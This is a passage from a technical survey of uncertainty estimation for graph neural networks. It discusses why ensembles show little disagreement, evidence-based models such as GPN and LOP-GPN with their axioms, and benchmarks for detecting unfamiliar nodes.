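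| Dataset | Task | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Node classification | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0% |
| Tolokers2 | Node classification | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| Cora | Node classification | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% |
| Artnetviews | Node regression | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| Chameleon | Node regression | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% |
| PEMS | Node regression | 2.51 | 2.39 | 12.7% |
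| MolHIV | Whole-graph classification | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| QM9-5% | Whole-graph regression | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% |

The gain was about 1% on Cora and below 1% on the other three classification datasets, compared with roughly 20% in the image studies that Vieira and colleagues use as a reference. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. The ECE on the three node classification datasets fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than it usually falls on homophilous graphs when a single temperature is fitted.

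The larger regression gains are less reliable. The gain on Chameleon varied widely between runs, and the ensemble's ECE, adapted for regression, rose from 13.7% to 26.6%. On PEMS, where the task is to fill in traffic speeds on a road network, the single network's NLL had a standard deviation of 0.39 between runs, three times the apparent gain.

PEMS is also where the ensemble's uncertainty estimates failed most clearly. A trivial predictor that gives every node the same mean and variance had an NLL of 1.37, much better than the ensemble's 2.39, even though the ensemble predicted the speeds more accurately. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose at nodes whose speeds were in its training data. A Gaussian process, which derives each prediction and its variance from the node's connections to labelled nodes, had an NLL of 0.98, and its uncertainty grew with distance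 from the labels. This comparison favours the Gaussian process because PEMS has no informative node features and speeds vary smoothly along roads.

To make the test nodes less like the training nodes, Vieira and colleagues also trained on nodes whose neighbours have few links to each other and tested on nodes whose neighbours have many. Predictions became much worse, with the explained variance on Artnetviews falling from 60% to 36%. The gain from an ensemble was below 1% on Tolokers2 and below 3% on Artnetviews, even though an ensemble should be most useful in this situation.

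### Better predictions or better uncertainty

A lower NLL can come from more accurate predictions or from better uncertainty estimates, so Vieira and colleagues separated the two effects. In regression, each member predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the members' variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part). If two members predict speeds of 50 and 54, each with a variance of 9, the ensemble predicts 52 with a variance of 9 + 4 = 13.

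They then kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with either one member's variance or only the aleatoric part. In the example, this would mean predicting 52 with a variance of 9. If the members' disagreement were informative, removing it should make the NLL worse. On Artnetviews and QM9-5%, the replacement made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging the means. On Chameleon, the ensemble's variance contributed somewhat more.

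In classification, the same probabilities determine both the predicted class and its confidence, so this replacement isn't possible. Vieira and colleagues instead subtracted the ensemble's NLL from the average NLL of its members. The difference, called Jensen's gap, is never negative and is zero only if all members give the true class the same probability. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average NLL is 1.204, the ensemble's is 0.693 and the gap is 0.511. If they give it 0.72 and 0.68, the gap is 0.0004. The measured gaps were close to zero on every classification dataset, and the best single networks sometimes matched the ensemble.

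Vieira and colleagues call this lack of disagreement epistemic collapse. The epistemic part of the entropy rarely exceeded 10% of the maximum possible entropy. In regression, the epistemic part was smaller than the aleatoric part, whereas an earlier study of images had found it about five times as large. The members computed nearly the same function with different weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally made predictions worse than a single member's, which shows that they had not converged to the same weights. Fort and colleagues also found very different weights in ensembles trained on images, but those members computed different functions.

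The comparison with images doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. SGC, the version of the GCN without nonlinear functions, is a logistic regression on averaged features. With weight decay, its training loss has exactly one minimum, so five fully trained copies would agree on every node, with or without links. The GCNs for Cora and CiteSeer had two layers, 20 hidden units and weight decay, so they may be close to this case. But the networks for Tolokers2, Artnetviews and Chameleon had 256 or 512 hidden units and no weight decay, so this explanation is incomplete. Ensembles of equally small networks trained on the same features without the links would be a better control.

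### A limit on disagreement

Vieira and colleagues offer an explanation based on message passing. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. If message passing also keeps each member's predictions similar between neighbours, the members can't disagree much at the nodes in between.

They measure smoothness by Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences across all links:

$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\text{links }\{i,j\}}(z_i-z_j)^2.$$

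The energy is zero if connected nodes all have the same value, and it grows as the values of neighbours differ more. Let $f$ be the predictions of a randomly chosen ensemble member, $\bar f$ their average over all possible random starts, and $e=f-\bar f$ the member's deviation. We need to assume that the expected energy of $f$ is at most a budget $\rho$ and that every member fits the labels exactly.

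The deviations average to zero, so the energies add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(f)]=\mathcal{E}(\bar f)+\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(e)].$$

The average prediction also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, the lowest energy of any predictions that do. This leaves at most $\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ for the deviations, which can be thought of as spare energy. Since the deviations are zero at the labelled nodes, they can't be large without using energy. Let $\lambda$ be the lowest energy of any deviation that is zero at those nodes and whose squares sum to 1. Then

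$$\sum_v \operatorname{Var}\big(f(v)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

A path of three nodes shows how this works. The end nodes have the labels 0 and 1, and the middle node has no label. If a member predicts $m$ there, its energy is

$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.5+2\,(m-0.5)^2.$$

The minimum energy is 0.5, at $m=0.5$, so a budget of 0.6 leaves 0.1 to spare. A deviation of 1 at the middle node adds 2 to the energy, one for each link, so $\lambda=2$ and the variance is at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. An ensemble reaches this limit if half of its members predict 0.28 and half predict 0.72, so members can choose different classes even with a variance of 0.05.

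The limit becomes looser when labelled nodes are further apart. Suppose the middle node is $k$ links from each end. A deviation of $a$ at the middle node uses the least energy when it rises in $k$ equal steps and falls in $k$ equal steps, and that energy is $2k(a/k)^2=2a^2/k$. With a spare energy of 0.1, the variance at the middle node is at most $0.05k$.

| Unlabelled nodes between the ends | Minimum energy | $\lambda$ | Limit on total variance | Limit at the middle node |
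|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.25 |

The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, which occurs when half the members predict 0 and half predict 1. With nine unlabelled nodes, the bound therefore no longer restricts the middle node. If the budget stayed at 0.6, the limits would be looser still, because the minimum energy also falls, which would raise the spare energy from 0.1 to 0.5.

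The full theorem allows for errors at the labelled nodes. If $S$ is the set of labelled nodes and the expected squared error at each is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the bound becomes

$$\lambda_\alpha\sum_v \operatorname{Var}\big(f(v)\big)\ \le\ (\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min})+\alpha\,\varepsilon^2\,|S| \qquad\text{for every }\alpha>0.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the labels to within $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda_\alpha$ is defined like $\lambda$, except that deviations at labelled nodes are allowed with a penalty of $\alpha$ times their squares. The theorem also covers classification, with squared distances between probability vectors. Every connected component of the graph must contain a labelled node. Across a component without one, such as an isolated cluster of unlabelled papers, members could differ by any constant without changing the energy.

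### How much the bound explains

In a small experiment that supports this idea, Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles on a path of 100 nodes, a few of them labelled. When the members ignored the links, their predictions differed widely between the labelled nodes. The deviations of GCN members were smoother along the path, and the predictions of deeper GCN members barely differed. Because only the network changed and the data stayed the same, this experiment tests the effect of message passing more cleanly than the comparison with images.

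For real graphs, the argument depends on whether the budget is small. Vieira and colleagues don't calculate the bound for any of the eight datasets. They rely on an earlier proof that the energy of a GCN's internal representations shrinks with each layer if the weights are small enough, but training doesn't guarantee that they will be.

A rough calculation for Cora suggests that the bound can be very loose. About 19% of its 5,429 links join papers of different classes. If all predictions were correct and fully confident, each of these links would contribute 2 to the energy, for a total of about 2,060. The minimum energy needed to fit the 140 training labels is at most about 480, which is the energy if every unlabelled paper has equal probabilities for all seven classes and only links to labelled papers contribute. The spare energy would therefore be at least 1,580, or about 0.6 for each of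 the 2,568 unlabelled papers. Because $\lambda$ is at most 1 if any unlabelled paper has a single link, the bound on the average variance would be at least 0.6, while the largest possible value is 0.86. An underconfident network would have a lower energy and a tighter bound, but accurate predictions add energy that the minimum based on training labels doesn't include.

Heterophily should loosen the limit further, because accurate predictions must then differ between neighbours. Chameleon, the heterophilous dataset, did show more disagreement than the other regression datasets in the main comparison. Vieira and colleagues caution that a looser limit allows disagreement but does not cause it. If all members learn the same changes between neighbours, they will still agree.

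The theorem covers only predictions for nodes, so it can't explain the small gains on the two molecular datasets. Disagreement between ensemble members can also vanish in models that don't use graphs. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes this for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. As each member averages more networks, the differences between those networks cancel and the members become more alike, even far from the training data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, show the same effect. The paper proposes that very wide networks act like such averages internally. This could apply to the wider GNNs, but probably not to those with 20 hidden units.

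The bound also doesn't account for how training selects among the functions it allows, and results on PEMS show that this matters. A Bayesian GCN with weights drawn from a fitted normal distribution had an NLL of 1.32, far better than the ensemble's 2.39. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' version, it treated only the weights as uncertain and kept the road network fixed. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members all settle on nearly the same function, while the Bayesian GCN spreads its predictions around one solution, within the limit set by the bound. This would reverse the pattern Fort and colleagues found on images, where random starts gave more variety than sampling around a solution.

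The Bayesian GCN's advantage is weak evidence for that reading, because the model only slightly beat the trivial predictor and had half as many hidden units as the ensemble members. Much of the problem on PEMS also seems to be that the predicted variances are too small. If the variance is constant and matches the actual errors, the NLL depends on the logarithm of the typical error. The typical error was 13.5 for the single GCN and 16.4 for the trivial predictor, so such a variance would give the GCN an NLL of at most about 1.37 + ln(13.5/16.4) = 1.18, which is better than the Bayesian GCN's. A single correction fitted on held-out speeds, similar to temperature scaling, might therefore fix most of the failure without using disagreement between networks.

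### Small disagreements can still rank nodes

An ensemble can still help find unfamiliar nodes when its members disagree little. Suppose that for every familiar node, two members assign the true class probabilities of 0.91 and 0.89. For every unfamiliar node, they assign their preferred class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65.

| | Members' probabilities | Epistemic uncertainty | Likelihood gain if the preferred class is correct |
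|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar nodes | 0.91 and 0.89 | 0.0008 bits | 0.006% |
| Unfamiliar nodes | 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.0086 bits | 0.26% |

Epistemic uncertainty is tiny in both groups, but it is about ten times as high for the unfamiliar nodes. Ranking nodes by it therefore places every unfamiliar node above every familiar one, which gives an AUROC of 100%. The likelihood gain is roughly proportional to the square of the disagreement, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the nodes. An ensemble can thus detect unfamiliar nodes even when it fails to measure how much uncertainty there is.

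Ensemble disagreement is worth the extra computation of training five networks only if a single network can't do as well. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports tests with withheld classes in which ensemble disagreement had an AUROC between 74% and 87% on three graphs, but the entropy of a single GCN did better on two of them. In the example, a single member's confidence of 0.91 or 0.75 would also separate the two groups. Disagreement adds information only when it ranks nodes differently from confidence, for instance when the members are all confident but choose different classes. Such cases are rare if the members compute nearly the same function. Training the members on resampled graphs might produce more of these cases, because the members would differ in their data as well as in their random initializations.

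## Axioms for connected nodes and the evidence models built on them

A single network can represent a whole range of probability vectors, without an ensemble, by outputting a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class, and its density at the probability vector $p$ is proportional to

$$\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}.$$

The parameters behave like counts. If they all equal 1, every probability vector is equally plausible, which is the usual starting point when there is no evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each observation of class $k$ multiplies the density by $p_k$, which adds 1 to $\alpha_k$. Eight observations of physics and two of biology turn (1, 1) into (9, 3). The mean probability of a class is its parameter divided by the total $\alpha_0$, so the mean for physics is now 9/12 = 0.75.

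The total $\alpha_0$ distinguishes cases that have the same confidence. Parameters of (1, 1) and (1000, 1000) both give physics a mean probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.29 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The first case reflects little evidence, while the second reflects strong evidence that both classes are equally likely. Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in several ways, including the negative total $-\alpha_0$ and the mutual information from the entropy split. These measures can rank nodes differently.

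### Getting a network to output evidence

The network changes only in its last layer, which replaces the softmax with a function whose outputs are never negative. The model treats these outputs as evidence $e_k$ and sets $\alpha_k=e_k+1$.

Training is harder, because a label gives a paper's class but not how much evidence the network should assign to it. A common loss averages $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class, over the whole Dirichlet distribution. With two classes, and $n$ counts for the true class and none for the other, this average is exactly $1/(n+1)$. It is 0.048 for 20 counts and 0.005 for 200, so the loss keeps falling as the network assigns more evidence to the true class. Modellers therefore add a term that favours spread-out distributions, and the weight they give it partly determines how much evidence the network assigns.

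For reasons like this, Damke and Hüllermeier, in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024), do not interpret the size of such estimates and test only whether they identify anomalous nodes. Results on images also call for caution, since evidence models were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar photographs in the benchmarks of Hofman and colleagues.

### Evidence from labelled papers nearby

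Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, appear to have been the first to make a GNN output Dirichlet distributions. They use the graph to supply the missing target for the amount of evidence. Each labelled node contributes evidence for its own class to every other node, and the contribution shrinks with the number of links $d$ between them:

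$$g(d)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=1$, a labelled paper contributes 0.24 counts if it is one link away, 0.05 if it is two links away and 0.004 if it is three. Adding 1 to each class total gives a target distribution for every node, and a penalty during training pulls the network's output towards this target. A second penalty keeps the class probabilities close to those of an ordinary GCN.

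Zhao and colleagues then compute two scores from the output. Vacuity measures missing evidence and equals $K/\alpha_0$ for $K$ classes. Dissonance measures conflicting evidence and, with two classes, equals twice the smaller evidence count divided by $\alpha_0$. In the two-class case, a paper with no evidence has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0, while a paper with ten counts for each class has a vacuity of 0.09 and a dissonance of 0.91. The entropy of the mean prediction is the same for both papers.

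On Cora, the two scores were useful for different tasks. Dissonance was better at identifying wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 79.6% for the entropy of a plain GCN. Vacuity was better at identifying papers from classes withheld from training (87.6% against 80.7%).

Much of the second result can come from graph distance alone. On Photo, vacuity had an AUROC of 64.0% without the distance-based target and 93.4% with it. When researchers withhold the labels of a whole class in a homophilous graph, its members tend to lie far from every labelled node, so distance can identify them. The target also ignores features, so a paper full of gibberish gets the same target as a normal paper if both are equally close to the same labelled papers.

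### Three requirements for connected nodes

Stadler and colleagues set out three axioms for homophilous graphs:

1. Without any influence from neighbours, a prediction depends only on the node's own features, and it becomes more uncertain as those features depart from the training data.
2. If a node's own features make its prediction epistemically more certain, its neighbours' predictions should also become more certain once the model uses the links.
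3. A node's aleatoric uncertainty should rise if its neighbours have high aleatoric uncertainty, or if their predictions conflict.

Copying uncertainty along links is not enough to meet the requirement about conflict, because a node between two conflicting neighbours should be uncertain even if neither neighbour is.

Stadler and colleagues deliberately kept the axioms informal so that they would apply to many models. To prove that a model satisfies them, one must first choose a formula for each kind of uncertainty. They use $-\alpha_0$ for epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the mean prediction for aleatoric uncertainty, although the standard split treats that entropy as total uncertainty.

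### How the Graph Posterior Network works

GPN computes a Dirichlet distribution for each node in four steps.

1. An encoder, a small neural network that doesn't use the links, maps the features of node $v$ to a short vector $z_v$.
2. For each class $c$, a normalising flow estimates how densely the training nodes of that class fill the region around $z_v$. A normalising flow is a chain of reversible transformations that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data, so the density at any point can be calculated exactly.
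3. The density, multiplied by a fixed "certainty budget" and the share of the class, gives the node's pseudo-count $\beta_{v,c}$. A density must integrate to 1, so the model can raise its evidence in one region only by lowering it elsewhere.
4. Personalised PageRank spreads the pseudo-counts over the graph. Adding 1 to each class's result gives the parameters of the final distribution.

Personalised PageRank comes from a random walk that starts at the node in question. At each step the walk stops with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The weight $\Pi_{vu}$ is the probability that a walk from $v$ stops at $u$, so close nodes usually count for more than distant ones, and the spread evidence is

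$$\beta^{\text{spread}}_{v,c}=\sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_{u,c}.$$

In practice, GPN approximates these weights by repeatedly mixing each node's own counts with the current counts of its neighbours.

This example reuses the path of three papers, with B linked to A and C, and sets $\varepsilon=0.1$. The features of A and C each provide 20 counts for physics, while B's text is so strange that it provides none.

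| Paper | Physics counts from its own features | After spreading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10.5 |
| B | 0 | 9.5 |
| C | 20 | 10.5 |

B now has a physics probability of 10.5/11.5 = 0.91, and its neighbours have lost almost half their evidence, as the axiom about spreading certainty requires. The count from B's own features shows that its text is strange, but after spreading, B is hard to distinguish from A and C.

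The weights sum to 1, so GPN averages evidence instead of accumulating it. A paper with 100 neighbours that each have 20 physics counts gets no more evidence than a paper with two such neighbours. This helps explain why Meneghini and colleagues found that the epistemic uncertainty of such models need not shrink with more data.

### What the proofs cover

Stadler and colleagues prove that the evidence for an isolated node almost always tends to zero as its feature vector grows without limit in a fixed direction. This result covers only extreme inputs. They acknowledge that GPN has no guarantees for unfamiliar nodes close to the training data, and that researchers disagree about whether a model should flag such nodes or tolerate them.

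The spreading of certainty follows from the weighted sum, because raising one term can't lower the total. This result holds when epistemic uncertainty is measured by $-\alpha_0$, but not for every measure. For example, if a paper with 20 physics counts gains one biology count, its total evidence rises, but its mutual information also rises slightly, from 0.0192 to 0.0200 nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

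The proof about conflict has two parts. The first is that the entropy of the pooled prediction is at least a weighted average of the neighbours' entropies, because entropy is concave. The second is that entropy rises when a neighbour gives less probability to the node's leading class. With three or more classes, whether entropy rises also depends on where the lost probability goes. For example, a change from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.39, 0.38, 0.23) lowers both the leading probability and the entropy.

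### Experiments with GPN

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods on eight graphs. In one test they withheld the labels of some classes and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for nodes of those classes. In another they replaced the features of single nodes with Gaussian noise. The table gives GPN's AUROC in per cent, computed from the evidence before or after spreading.

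| Graph | Unseen class, before | Unseen class, after | Noisy features, before | Noisy features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 81.0 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 56.5 |
| Photo | 76.6 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 62.2 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 55.9 |

Spreading evidence helps with unseen classes because their members tend to link to each other and so share their lack of evidence. For unseen classes in these graphs, GPN beat the disagreement of a GCN ensemble by 3 to 12 percentage points. For single noisy nodes, spreading has the effect seen at paper B and leaves the score only a little better than chance. Users therefore need to know which kind of unfamiliarity they are looking for before they choose a score.

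The separate evidence score also makes GPN robust to bad features. When Stadler and colleagues perturbed the features of 80% of the nodes in CoraML with Gaussian noise, GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the accuracy of the other methods fell by more than 50% with only 20% of the nodes affected. Noisy nodes produce almost no evidence, so they contribute little to the weighted sum. However, Gaussian noise is an easy case because it looks nothing like the word features of a real paper.

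A more natural check is to look at the papers with the highest uncertainty under GPN. When uncertainty was computed from each paper's own features alone, many of the most uncertain papers had short or odd abstracts, such as one that read "Internal Report 97-01". After GPN spread evidence through the citation network, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lay outside the network's largest connected part.

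### Whether more data can settle a conflict

Damke and Hüllermeier accept that neighbours should influence each other but question whether conflict between them is aleatoric, since more data might resolve it. In node classification, more data means a larger graph, so whether the conflict is resolved depends on how neighbourhoods grow. In a grid of pixels or a molecule, a node keeps the same few neighbours however large the graph becomes, so a conflict between them persists. In a citation or social network, old nodes keep gaining links. Under the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of such growth, a node's expected number of links doubles when the graph becomes four times as large. If the graph is homophilous, most of the new neighbours share the node's class and eventually outnumber the neighbours from other classes.

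Suppose there are two classes and each neighbour has an 80% chance of sharing a paper's class. Two neighbours will conflict 32% of the time, but with 20 neighbours, the chance that at least half belong to the wrong class is only 0.3%. Most conflicts between two neighbours therefore occur by chance because the sample is small. However, a paper that truly belongs to both fields may keep an even split however many citations it gains, and this part of the argument depends on there being no such papers.

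Their model, LOP-GPN, keeps GPN's encoder, densities and PageRank weights but combines the neighbours' distributions differently. GPN's averaging of counts is equivalent to multiplying the neighbours' densities, each raised to the power of its weight. Statisticians call this log-linear opinion pooling. LOP-GPN uses linear pooling, which averages the densities themselves:

$$Q_v^{\text{GPN}}(p)\ \propto\ \prod_u Q_u(p)^{\Pi_{vu}},\qquad\qquad Q_v^{\text{LOP}}(p)=\sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,Q_u(p).$$

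Suppose a paper's prediction depends on two equally weighted neighbours with evidence (20, 0) and (0, 20). With the uniform prior, the neighbours' distributions are Dirichlet (21, 1) and Dirichlet (1, 21).

GPN averages the counts to (10, 10), adds the prior and gets Dirichlet (11, 11), which has a narrow peak around a physics probability of 0.5. Its total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, but only 0.02 nats of this is epistemic. The result is near-certainty that the two classes are equally likely, even though both neighbours' distributions make a probability near 0.5 extremely implausible. For example, the density of Dirichlet (21, 1) at 0.5 is 0.00002.

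LOP-GPN keeps both peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. The total uncertainty is again 0.69 nats, but 0.53 of it is epistemic. A formula from Meneghini and colleagues splits that 0.53 into 0.02 from the neighbours' own epistemic uncertainty and 0.51 from the disagreement between them.

The two answers lead to opposite decisions about collecting more data. Under GPN, more data could remove at most 3% of the uncertainty, so a library sorting its papers should stop collecting data and file this one under both subjects. Under LOP-GPN, more data could remove about three quarters of the uncertainty, so it would be worth labelling more related papers or waiting for new citations.

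Adding neighbours to the example tests both answers. Each new neighbour has 20 counts for its class, and all neighbours have equal weight.

| Physics and biology neighbours | Total | GPN, aleatoric | GPN, epistemic | LOP-GPN, aleatoric | LOP-GPN, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

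If eight physics papers arrive, the total falls to 0.40 nats under both methods. GPN counts this as a fall in aleatoric uncertainty, which more data should not be able to reduce, so LOP-GPN's classification was correct for this paper. If the new papers split evenly, LOP-GPN still labels 0.53 nats as reducible, although having five times as many neighbours has reduced none of it, so GPN's classification was correct. The library would need to know which kind of growth to expect, and neither formula includes that information.

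One formal advantage of log-linear pooling is that GPN gives the same result whether it updates before or after pooling, as long as the new observation adds the same counts to every neighbour. With a mixture, a proper update would also have to change the neighbours' weights, because the observation fits some of their distributions better than others.

### Results for mixing

Damke and Hüllermeier compared GPN and LOP-GPN on six citation and shopping graphs by rejecting the most uncertain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN at almost every rejection rate. The exceptions occurred on three graphs when mutual information was the uncertainty measure. In those cases, LOP-GPN's accuracy fell once only the predictions rated least uncertain remained.

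Mutual information also did badly at finding unseen classes when computed from LOP-GPN. On CoraML its AUROC was 45.2%, slightly worse than chance, compared with 82.5% when computed from a GPN with the same link weights. GPN had the higher AUROC on five of the six graphs.

The weakness that Wimmer and colleagues found in the entropy split may explain this. A paper with no evidence has a mutual information of 0.19 nats, compared with 0.53 for the paper with two conflicting neighbours. LOP-GPN's aleatoric score reverses this order, with 0.50 nats for the paper without evidence and 0.17 for the other. Although an aleatoric score is meant to measure irreducible randomness rather than missing knowledge, on CoraML it detected unseen classes better than the epistemic score did, with an AUROC of 88.5%.

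Another reported advantage of LOP-GPN is less certain. In the test with Gaussian noise on CoraML, Damke and Hüllermeier list an accuracy of 81.7% for LOP-GPN and 17.9% for GPN, whereas Stadler and colleagues had reported 81.5% for GPN. Stadler and colleagues label their figure as accuracy on familiar data, so the two papers may not have scored the same nodes. But GPN's accuracy under milder noise is nearly the same in both papers (80.4% and 81.0%), and Damke and Hüllermeier used the earlier paper's code and data splits. The gap under Gaussian noise may therefore come from a difference in how the two teams ran GPN.

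### Two attempts to repair GPN

*Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization* (Hart, Lou and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in GPN's encoder. The encoder is trained only to separate the known classes, so it can discard any information that doesn't help with that. For example, the phrase "actor critic" doesn't help distinguish papers on support vector machines from papers on neural networks. If those are the known classes, an encoder that drops the phrase may place papers on reinforcement learning, an unseen class, among papers from the known classes, and GPN would then assign them a lot of evidence.

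Their remedy aims to keep clusters of unfamiliar nodes together by penalising either the squared distance between linked nodes' encoded vectors or the difference between their predicted Dirichlet distributions. With better tuning and the distance penalty, GPN's AUROC for unseen classes rose from 70.7% to 79.0% on CiteSeer and from 73.9% to 81.8% on PubMed. Much of the gain came from tuning. On CiteSeer, new settings and a different activation function had already raised the AUROC to 78.0%, so the penalty added only one point. On PubMed it added 3.4 points. The penalty also assumes homophily, and Hart and colleagues expect it to be less effective where neighbours differ in class.

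*CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses no fixed pooling rules. It runs an ordinary GNN over the features and links, then estimates class densities and evidence. The network can learn from the data how to treat conflicting neighbours, but its uncertainty is not guaranteed to satisfy any of the axioms.

In the same tests, CUQ-GNN's accuracy was close to GPN's or higher on the full graphs, and it approached 100% as the models rejected more predictions. GPN more often had the best score for unseen classes. Under Gaussian noise on CoraML, the three versions of CUQ-GNN had accuracies between 27% and 31%, far below LOP-GPN's 81.7%. This happens because CUQ-GNN passes messages before estimating evidence, so noise from one node enters its neighbours' representations before the model can detect that it is unfamiliar.

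### What axioms can establish

Stadler and colleagues use the axioms to identify models that behave unreasonably. They rule out label propagation because it ignores features, so it can't become less certain about an isolated paper with a strange text. They also rule out the original Posterior Network, which ignores links and therefore can't react to conflicting neighbours.

A model can satisfy the axioms and still give incorrect uncertainty, because the axioms constrain only the direction of a change. If GPN multiplied every pseudo-count by 100, all three of its proofs would still hold. In the example with two neighbours, Dirichlet (11, 11) would become Dirichlet (1001, 1001), and the epistemic uncertainty would fall from 0.022 to about 0.0002 nats. Both values are consistent with the axioms, so choosing between them requires data on how often such predictions are wrong, or on how they change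 as evidence arrives.

A lack of homophily affects the axioms and GPN differently. In a graph where physics papers link only to biology papers, a confident neighbour is still informative, so certainty can reasonably spread. GPN fails there because it copies the neighbour's class. It would again give paper B in the three-paper path a physics probability of 0.91, even though B would be a biology paper. A method that can represent heterophily, such as NETCONF, can avoid this error.

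The axiom about conflicting neighbours can be wrong. Suppose that a third class, biophysics, consists of papers that each cite one physics paper and one biology paper, while all other papers cite only their own field. A paper that cites both fields is then certain to be biophysics, yet the axiom requires higher aleatoric uncertainty because its neighbours conflict. Stadler and colleagues restrict their axioms to homophilous graphs and say that GPN doesn't address heterophilous ones.

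Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, start from the information each layer of the network holds about a node's class. With independent inputs, a later layer can only lose information from an earlier one. In a GNN, it can also gain information, because each layer reaches nodes one link further away. On a heterophilous graph, those nodes differ from the node itself, so each layer may hold information about its class that the others lack.

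Fuchsgruber and colleagues therefore join a node's representations from all layers and estimate how close the result lies to its nearest neighbours in the training data. This method needs no retraining and doesn't spread certainty along links. They report that it gives the best epistemic uncertainty estimates on heterophilous graphs and, on homophilous graphs, matches other methods that work with any GNN. The score measures only how unfamiliar a node is, so it doesn't show whether a conflict between the node's neighbours in the graph would disappear with more data.

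## Tests that ask a model to detect unfamiliar nodes

Most researchers test a score for epistemic uncertainty indirectly. They mix familiar nodes with nodes that the network should know little about, and use AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two groups. The result also depends on how the researchers created the unfamiliar nodes and where those nodes are in the graph.

### How researchers create unfamiliar nodes

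| Kind of change | Usual procedure | Example of what it simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes | Withhold the labels of some classes in training and treat their nodes as unfamiliar | A new type of user joins a social network |
| Small feature change | Replace a paper's words with random words drawn at their usual frequencies | A text with ordinary vocabulary but no coherent subject |
| Large feature change | Replace the features with Gaussian noise | Data from another domain |
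| Changed links | Train on nodes with mostly same-class neighbours and test on those with few, or generate random links | Shoppers start to buy different products together |
| Another graph or period | Train on one region's users or on older papers, and test on others | A model moves to a new country or stays in use for years |

Changed links can be hard to notice when the features still look normal. Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) argue in *What Information Matters?* that standard training lets a network rely on features alone or links alone, so it may stay confident when only the other changes. Their detector, TIDE, trains one network on features, one on links and one on both. It penalises overlap between what the three learn and uses only the third to detect unfamiliar nodes.

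Many of these tests are transductive, so the unfamiliar nodes affect the network's weights and aren't entirely new to it. The tests in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* avoid this by deleting the unfamiliar nodes and their links before training and restoring them afterwards.

In a citation network, a paper from an unfamiliar field may cite ten ordinary physics papers. Message passing then makes it look more like physics and makes the physics papers look slightly less familiar. The same unfamiliar papers can therefore be easy to detect when they cite each other and hard to detect when they cite familiar ones. Tests on images don't have this problem, because the model classifies each image separately. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a digit classifier on letters, adding a letter to the test set couldn't change the score of any digit.

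### The energy score

A trained network's logits already provide a possible detection score. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, took a score from work on images, the energy, and applied it to GNNs:

$$E_i=-\log\sum_c \exp(z_{i,c}).$$

Here $z_{i,c}$ is the logit of node $i$ for class $c$. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus that logit, and low energy indicates a familiar node. If we treat $\exp(z_{i,c})$ as the evidence for class $c$, the energy is minus the logarithm of the total evidence, so it is similar to the score $-\alpha_0$ from the previous section.

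Energy uses information that the softmax discards. Logits of (4, 1) and (1, −2) both give a confidence of 0.95, but their energies are −4.05 and −1.05. If an unfamiliar input lowers all logits equally, its energy rises while its confidence stays the same.

The usual training loss, however, depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the level of the energy. Wu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar nodes. This can be checked for a small gradient step of size $\eta$ applied directly to the logits of one training node. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y$ is the true class, the energy changes by about

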